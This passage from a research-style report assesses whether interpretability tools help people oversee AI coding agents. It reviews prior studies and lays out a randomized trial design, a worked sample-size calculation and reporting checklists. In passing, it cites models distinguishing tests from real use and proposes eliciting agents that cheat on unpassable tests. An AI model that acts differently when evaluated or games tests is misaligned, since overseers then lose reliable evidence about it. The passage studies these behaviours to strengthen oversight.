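| Kinds of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6, not significantly different |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The first row shows a modest increase in volume. The second shows a large increase in quality but may overstate it, because the students themselves decided whether each message had exposed a failure, and with AI help they did so after seeing a tool's assessment. The tool flagged a failure in 275 of 310 replies, and students entered the same type of failure as the tool in 264 of those cases. They counted only 51 messages as successful, so they did not accept every flag as a success, but the flags could have led them to count borderline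 replies that they would otherwise have dismissed.

When students had AI help but wrote their own messages, 12.9% of those messages succeeded, compared with 4.4% of the messages they wrote without help. The suggestions may have taught them better strategies, as some students said, but the increase could also appear if their messages were no better and only their judgments had changed. Experts could distinguish between these explanations by scoring all the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help, as Park and colleagues recommend for future studies.

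The reports raise a similar problem, because their extra length mostly reflects the tool's writing. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word, and one admitted to spending little time on the content. The suggestions did help students try a wider range of strategies. This result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the replies, and it is the study's best evidence that AI help improved the search itself.

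### People using tools that read a model's internals

None of these agent studies tested an interpretability tool. The traces, check marks and flags came from a model's outputs or actions, or from another model's evaluation of them.

Searches of research preprints in December 2026 found no controlled study comparing people's oversight decisions with and without a tool that reads a model's internals. The searches were limited, so such a study may exist, perhaps inside an AI company.

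Apart from the auditing games, studies of people using these tools mostly test whether a tool is usable or its output understandable. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five doctoral students 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic. The students liked being able to rank features by how often the model made mistakes when each feature was active. But the tool showed only a few words around each example, so they sometimes could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Some also found the features hard to interpret. The study had no comparison group and did not score how well the students found faults.

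*ConceptViz* (2025) tested how well a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features helped 12 computer science students understand those features. In *C²R* (2026), three people each predicted 450 times whether a feature would be active, mainly to check that an AI judge gave similar answers. Such tests can show that a label makes sense to people, but a reviewer also needs to know whether an active feature means something is wrong.

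*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) examined mistakes by an image-recognition model. In over 30% of them, switching off a single internal feature corrected the answer. The researchers asked people whether they could see the pattern behind such a feature in the misclassified image, with randomly chosen features as a comparison. People rarely picked the random ones. This is evidence that people can recognise what confused a model once someone has identified the mistake and the feature responsible, but an overseer has to find the mistake first.

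In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had an AI model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using different kinds of evidence. Some of the evidence came from the internal activity of a second model that had read the passage. Human reviewers helped to grade 240 reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports that used only evidence from the passage itself averaged 4.52 for tying claims to the passage, while those that used only internal evidence averaged 3.25. Reports that used both kinds scored 4.50 on this measure and were rated slightly more useful, at 4.92 against 4.68, but they also misused evidence more.

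Yoo also gave the AI writer internal evidence from the wrong passage. The writer cited 96% of the sparse autoencoder labels from that passage, about the same as the 93% it cited when they came from the right one. In 39 of the 60 reports, reviewers rated both correctness and misuse of evidence high. The writer could understand the policy by reading it, so its conclusions were often sound even when the evidence had nothing to do with the case. A person using the code-review panel might similarly reach a decision from the code and then cite whichever labels sound relevant.

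The table sets out how close the existing work comes to a direct test. No study has a "yes" in all three columns.

| Study | Did people use the tool? | Did they make an oversight decision? | Was there a fair comparison without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Yoo | No, an AI model did | No, people graded its reports | Yes |
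| Sheshadri and colleagues | No, an AI agent did | No, the agent did | Yes |

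## How to design a trial of an interpretability tool

A direct test of the code-review panel would compare people who use it while deciding which changes to approve with similar people who make the same decisions without it. Medical trials provide most of the method, but AI agents differ from patients in ways that affect the design.

### Where the medical comparison fails

Serious AI failures are probably much rarer than the outcomes that medical trials count. In the kidney-alert trial, about a fifth of patients got worse, needed dialysis or died. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 agent sessions causes serious harm, and a company wants to know whether the panel halves that rate. It would need about 470,000 reviewed sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of realistic size therefore has to count flaws caught in prepared material and leave changes in actual harm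 to be measured by later monitoring.

It is also harder than in medicine to establish which answers are correct. Physicians disagree too, as they did in the Nigerian study, but no laboratory test can show that an agent's code is free of faults. Researchers have to decide before the trial which pieces of work are flawed, and their mistakes can hide a tool's benefit. If they label 80 pieces as sound but overlook subtle faults in four of them, a reviewer who finds all four faults will be scored as raising four false alarms. A tool that was unusually good at revealing subtle faults would then seem to make reviewers too suspicious.

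Models also change within months. METR (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology tasks with or without language models. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. Even a model that keeps its name can change. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies, one of whom had noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update.

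Researchers can save the agent's work and the panel's output before the trial so that neither changes partway through. The trial will still test only one version of the agent and the panel. Because developers train a sparse autoencoder on one model's activity, a new model needs new features and labels, which may be better or worse than the old ones. METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year and notes that adding another model costs little once researchers have recruited the participants.

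An AI agent, unlike a tumour, may behave differently when it is being examined. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5. An interpretability tool that reveals faults in obvious tests may not reveal them in ordinary work, so the trial should include both.

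This difference could also reveal which work is flawed. If all the flawed work came from staged tasks and all the sound work from real ones, participants could use a label such as "artificial scenario" to identify the flawed work without finding any fault in it. Researchers therefore need flawed and sound examples from both sources.

### What each group sees

In the example trial, reviewers judge saved transcripts of a coding agent's work. Each transcript contains the user's request, the agent's messages and actions, the final code and the test results. Researchers randomly assign the reviewers to three groups. The first sees only the transcripts (the AI-only arm), and the second also sees the panel. The third sees the transcripts and a panel whose labels are uninformative because they come from a randomly chosen transcript of a similar task.

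The uninformative panel is worth the expense because random highlights improved accuracy almost as much as real ones in the hotel-review experiment. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of flaws with the transcript alone, 56% with uninformative labels and 60% with real ones. Only four of the ten points gained would then come from the information in the labels. The other six might come from reviewers rechecking the code because a panel is there.

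*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the most detailed guidance on such trials, makes 33 recommendations. One is to give the control group an interface with the same layout as the real one but with the AI features disabled. Adding labels that look real to the control interface would also help with blinding, which means keeping people from knowing which group they are in. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that blinding is often infeasible because participants can see whether they have AI. Here, reviewers in both groups would see labels without knowing which kind they had.

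To run this trial ethically, researchers should warn everyone in advance that some labels may be unhelpful, and explain the design afterwards. The warning may make reviewers trust the real panel less than they would at work. Researchers should also run a pilot to check that the random labels look plausible, since reviewers will soon ignore labels about databases on a change to a login page.

All groups get the same total time, such as 1,000 minutes for 100 transcripts. If the panel takes a minute to read, its users have an average of nine minutes per transcript for everything else, so the result reflects the time spent reading it. If they got an extra minute per transcript, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the panel or from the longer review. Researchers should still record the time spent on each transcript, because a panel that saves time without reducing accuracy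 would also be useful.

The result also depends on what other help the reviewers have. One of Paskov's interviewees noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any gain is relative to some earlier technology. If a company already uses a second AI model to read transcripts and mark suspicious lines, reviewers in every group should have those marks. Otherwise researchers might credit the panel with finding problems the existing tool would have found. Reviewers might also paste transcripts into their own chatbot. Researchers can limit this with restricted laptops and by letting reviewers admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

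### Reviewers and their training

The participants should be programmers who review code as part of their jobs, preferably from several companies. Students would cost less, but the result might not apply to professionals. One of Paskov's interviewees recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Before random assignment, each reviewer judges a set of transcripts without any panel. Researchers use this baseline to balance skill across the groups and adjust for any remaining differences. The 2026 guidelines recommend also measuring experience with AI, since it may affect how much people benefit.

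Untrained people may not use a tool well enough for a fair test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that people given AI in these evaluations often use it less than researchers expect. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help with failed experiments.

Every reviewer in the worked trial therefore gets two hours of training, with practice transcripts and the correct answers. The AI-only group practises for the same length of time without labels, because otherwise the panel groups might do better only from extra practice at finding faults. Both panel groups practise with real labels, because reviewers who practised with random labels and saw the answers would quickly learn that the labels were useless. But people who have learned to rely on real labels may be misled by random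 ones, which would exaggerate the real panel's advantage over the random one. The main comparison should therefore be between the real panel group and the AI-only group.

Reviewers don't see the correct answers while they judge the scored transcripts. Continued feedback might make the panel more useful, as the pooled studies suggested, but testing this would require a much larger trial. The 2026 guidelines estimate that testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people as testing a single factor.

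### Flaws that the agent makes itself

The cleanest way to plant an error is to change one fact in a case known to be sound. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, did this with chemistry laboratory results that an instructor had prepared, and had ChatGPT review them. ChatGPT detected three of five changes when asked for a routine evaluation. It also raised speculative concerns about the unchanged case, so a trial needs sound cases too. In one conversation it eventually identified an error of scale but kept a wrong conclusion that depended on it. Lavinda therefore scores detection and repair separately.

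Planting flaws by editing finished work is a poor way to test an interpretability tool. If a researcher deletes a password check from a saved transcript, the tool will still show the model's activity from when it wrote the check. Running the edited transcript through the model would show its activity while reading the flaw, which may differ from its activity while producing one.

The agent therefore has to produce the flaw itself. Researchers could run it many times on the same task, under conditions that make cheating likely, such as a test that can't be passed honestly. They could then pair a run in which it cheated with one in which it reported the problem. Each reviewer would see only one transcript from each pair. Training the agent to misbehave would be easier, but it could leave unusual signs that make the panel look better than it is.

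About half of the flaws should come from ordinary use, such as those that later caused an outage. These natural flaws are more realistic than planted ones, but they include only flaws that somebody eventually found. Researchers should report results for the two kinds separately. If the panel increases detection by 15 percentage points for planted flaws and 3 for natural ones, a company should expect a benefit closer to 3.

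Two experienced engineers, working without a time limit, check every transcript before the trial. They should not see the panel, because its labels could influence their verdicts, which researchers later use to judge the panel. If the engineers disagree about a transcript, researchers leave it out of the main analysis and report how many transcripts they removed.

### Counting flaws at a fixed false-alarm rate

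Each reviewer judges 100 transcripts, of which 20 are flawed. For each transcript, the reviewer decides whether to approve or block the change, rates the chance of a flaw from 0 to 100, and marks where any flaw is. The primary endpoint is the share of flaws caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Researchers can calculate this endpoint from the ratings. A false-alarm rate of 10% allows eight false alarms among the 80 sound transcripts. If a reviewer rated exactly eight sound transcripts above 65, researchers count as caught every flawed transcript that the reviewer also rated above 65. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of everything will give higher ratings to both sound and flawed transcripts, so their score on this measure will not improve.

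The threshold is imprecise because it depends on only 80 ratings, and many reviewers will use the same few round numbers. Researchers should decide in advance how to handle tied ratings and include the threshold's imprecision in their margin of error. They should also report the actual decisions to approve or block, since nobody will adjust reviewers' thresholds for them at work.

The 2026 guidelines recommend choosing one primary endpoint in advance, which stops researchers from measuring a dozen outcomes and reporting whichever improved. They also recommend analyzing all participants in their assigned groups, including those who never opened the tool. A separate analysis can estimate the benefit for people who used it.

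Researchers should report results separately for cases where the AI was right (sound transcripts) and cases where it was wrong (flawed transcripts). They should also split the results by whether the panel's labels looked suspicious. They can do this even for the AI-only arm, because they know which labels the panel would have shown. The table gives invented results for an average reviewer at the fixed false-alarm rate.

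| Transcript | Panel's labels | Number of transcripts | Flagged without the panel | Flagged with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Point to the fault | 12 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Flawed | Look innocent | 8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Sound | Look innocent | 70 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Sound | Look suspicious | 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Reviewers catch 12 of the 20 flaws (60%) with the panel and 10 (50%) without it, and each group raises eight false alarms. But reviewers with the panel miss slightly more of the flaws that its labels don't reveal. If those flaws are the most dangerous ones, the company might be better off without the panel, even though reviewers catch more flaws overall with it.

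### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from 50% to 60%. If all judgments were independent, the number of flawed transcripts that each group would need to judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

A gain of ten points is less ambitious than it may sound. Only a fifth of the transcripts are flawed, so it would increase the share of correct decisions by two points, which is within the range of zero to three suggested earlier.

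Judgments by the same reviewer are not independent, because some reviewers are better at finding flaws than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between reviewers. It is 0 if all reviewers are equally good, and 1 if each reviewer either catches every flaw or misses every flaw.

The design effect is the factor by which researchers must increase the number of judgments to allow for this similarity. If each reviewer judges m flawed transcripts, it is

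1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 20 flawed transcripts per reviewer and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group needs about 385 × 2.9 = 1,117 judgments of flawed transcripts, which takes 56 reviewers. The three groups together need 168 reviewers and about 2,800 hours of reviewing, not counting training and the baseline test.

The table shows how the number changes with the share of flawed transcripts, if each reviewer still judges 100.

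| Share of transcripts that are flawed | Flaws per reviewer | Design effect | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 385 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.4 | 108 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.9 | 74 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.9 | 56 |
| 40% | 40 | 4.9 | 48 |

Doubling the number of flaws from 20 to 40 reduces the number of reviewers needed per group by only eight. Even with unlimited flaws, each group would need 39 reviewers, because more judgments by the same people provide little information about how other people would perform.

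The ICC of 0.1 is an assumption, and researchers should check it in a pilot. If it were 0.2, each group would need 93 reviewers. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should publish the ICC, which makes it easier to combine the results of several trials.

The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold for statistical significance, P < 0.005 instead of P < 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. This would raise the requirement from 56 reviewers per group to 95. A company deciding whether to adopt a cheap tool could reasonably use the usual threshold, but researchers who want to claim that interpretability improves oversight should meet the stricter one, because others will build on that claim.

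The calculation allows for differences between reviewers but not between flaws. Some flaws are much harder to find than others, as the experiment with silent faults showed. If every reviewer judged the same 20 flaws, the trial could estimate the tool's effect precisely for those flaws but poorly for any others. Researchers could instead draw each reviewer's 20 from a pool of 200. About six reviewers in each group would then judge each flaw, and the results would cover a much wider range of flaws.

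### When flaws are rare

If 1% of an agent's transcripts are flawed in ordinary use, a reviewer would have to judge 2,000 transcripts to see 20 flawed ones. At ten minutes each, that is more than eight weeks of full-time work. Using a higher share of flawed transcripts in the trial saves time, but it may make reviewers more alert than they would be at work.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

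Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

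Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report them but no worse at telling them from other things. They miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. In a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues, radiologists' ability to distinguish abnormal chest images from normal ones also did not change significantly as the share of abnormal images varied from 2% to 28%. This is another reason to compare groups at a fixed false-alarm rate, which removes the effect of reluctance to raise the alarm. But searching an image takes seconds and judging a transcript takes minutes, so rarity might affect code reviewers differently.

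All the groups in the worked trial see the same share of flaws, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the panel's benefit may depend on how common flaws are. When flaws are rare, a suspicious label might help more by alerting an inattentive reviewer, or it might help less because reviewers who have found nothing for a week may stop opening the panel.

Researchers can test this by adding groups that see few flawed transcripts. If 5% of transcripts are flawed, the panel and AI-only groups would need 108 reviewers each. If 1% are flawed, it would be more efficient for each group to have 385 reviewers who judge 100 transcripts each (38,500 reviews) than 56 reviewers who judge 2,000 each (112,000 reviews). The reviewers' instructions and practice transcripts should not reveal the true share of flawed transcripts in the scored set.

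A cheaper option is to follow the mammography study and slip a few known flaws into reviewers' normal work over several months. The company must make sure the flawed changes can never reach users, even if a reviewer approves them. Wolfe and colleagues also found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback reduced the effect by helping people keep a better threshold when they returned to searching for rare targets.

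Even if reviewers stay equally alert, a larger share of their flags will be false in everyday work than in the trial, because flawed transcripts are rarer there. With the panel, 60% of the transcripts they flag in the trial are flawed, but at a natural rate of 1% only about 6% would be. Anyone using the trial to predict reviewers' workload should allow for this.

### From bench test to deployment

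A trial of this size is worth running only if the panel has passed cheaper tests. Guo and colleagues suggest measuring how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from an explanation alone, before recruiting participants. In their X-ray example, similar cases provided more information about the disease than feature attributions did, though both provided far less than the patient's full record. Researchers could test whether the panel's labels help a simple statistical model separate flawed transcripts from sound ones. If they don't, a large trial would probably be a waste of money.

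The next step is a pilot with perhaps a dozen reviewers, to find out whether they understand the labels and where they get stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies in general should aim for rich description and that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for them. That is good advice for a pilot, which is too small to measure a modest effect. But a company still needs the laboratory trial to find out whether reviewers catch more flaws with the panel.

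If the trial finds a worthwhile benefit, one or two teams can start using the panel on real changes. Medicine has a reporting standard for this kind of small live study, called DECIDE-AI. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It covers safety, how people interact with the system, and how their performance changes as they gain experience. Researchers don't need a comparison group at this stage, and they may improve the system during the study as long as they report what they changed.

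The experts considered an item on interpretability but left it out. Some argued that a system's output can be clinically valuable whether or not people can interpret it, and there was no accepted way to measure interpretability. A trial of the interpretability panel doesn't need such a measure, because it measures the decisions people make with the panel.

A company can also run an experiment while it deploys the tool more widely. One of Paskov's interviewees observed that companies often introduce products in phases anyway, because they can't give them to everyone at once. A company with 40 teams could give the panel to ten more each month, in random order. Each month, it could compare the teams that have the panel with those still waiting, so a new version of the agent would affect both groups.

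During this period, the company should record outages, security breaches, good changes that reviewers blocked, review times, and how often reviewers opened the panel. It should decide in advance what results would make it stop. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks. Someone doing systemic oversight has to do this monitoring, because a reviewer sees too few changes to notice if the panel becomes less accurate.

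The company should keep monitoring after every team has the panel, and each update to the agent or the panel is a reason to repeat the bench test. This approach works best when a company can reverse its decisions. Here the company can switch off the panel at any time, although reviewers who depend on it may need practice before they work as well without it.

### How to judge a published study

Readers can judge a trial only if researchers report what they did. CONSORT-AI, the medical reporting standard for randomized trials of AI, adds 14 items to the usual requirements. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) explains why each one matters. Researchers should state which version of the system they used, what skills its users needed and how its output contributed to decisions. They should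 also analyze the system's errors or explain why they did not. Liu and colleagues left out systems that keep learning during use, which were rare in medicine at the time.

The 2026 guidelines include a template for stating results that makes them harder to overstate. A claim about the panel might read: "Among professional reviewers judging saved transcripts from one coding agent, access to the panel raised the share of flaws caught at a 10% false-alarm rate by 8 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 15), compared with the transcripts alone, over three days." Claims about other agents, longer use or less experienced reviewers would need more evidence.

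Following a standard doesn't guarantee a good study. Vasey and colleagues warn that DECIDE-AI sets minimum requirements for reporting and does not measure quality, and nobody has yet tested whether the 2026 guidelines lead to better trials. The checklist below focuses on the problems most likely to change a study's conclusion. The first question matters most, because a study without the right comparison can't show what an explanation adds.

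| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Did the groups differ only in the explanation? | The same AI output, time, training and other tools for everyone |
| Did chance decide who got the tool? | Random assignment, with everyone included in the main analysis |
| Would the participants do this work in real life? | Professionals, or a good reason to expect similar results from others |
| How do the researchers know which outputs were wrong? | Checks that they finished before the trial, without using the tool |
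| Where did the flaws come from? | Some from ordinary use, with separate results for planted ones |
| Could extra suspicion explain the gain? | False alarms as well as flaws caught |
| What happened when the AI was wrong? | Separate results for right and wrong output, and for misleading explanations |
| How common were flaws? | The share in the study and at work, and preferably a test with rare flaws |
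| Are there enough people and enough different cases? | An analysis that allows for repeated judgments by the same person |
| How precise is the result? | A confidence interval, compared with the smallest benefit worth having |
| Did the researchers choose the main measure in advance? | A public plan with a date before the trial began |
| Which model and tool did they test? | Exact versions, and whether either changed during the study |
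| Who ran the study? | Independent researchers, or a clear statement of the developers' role |
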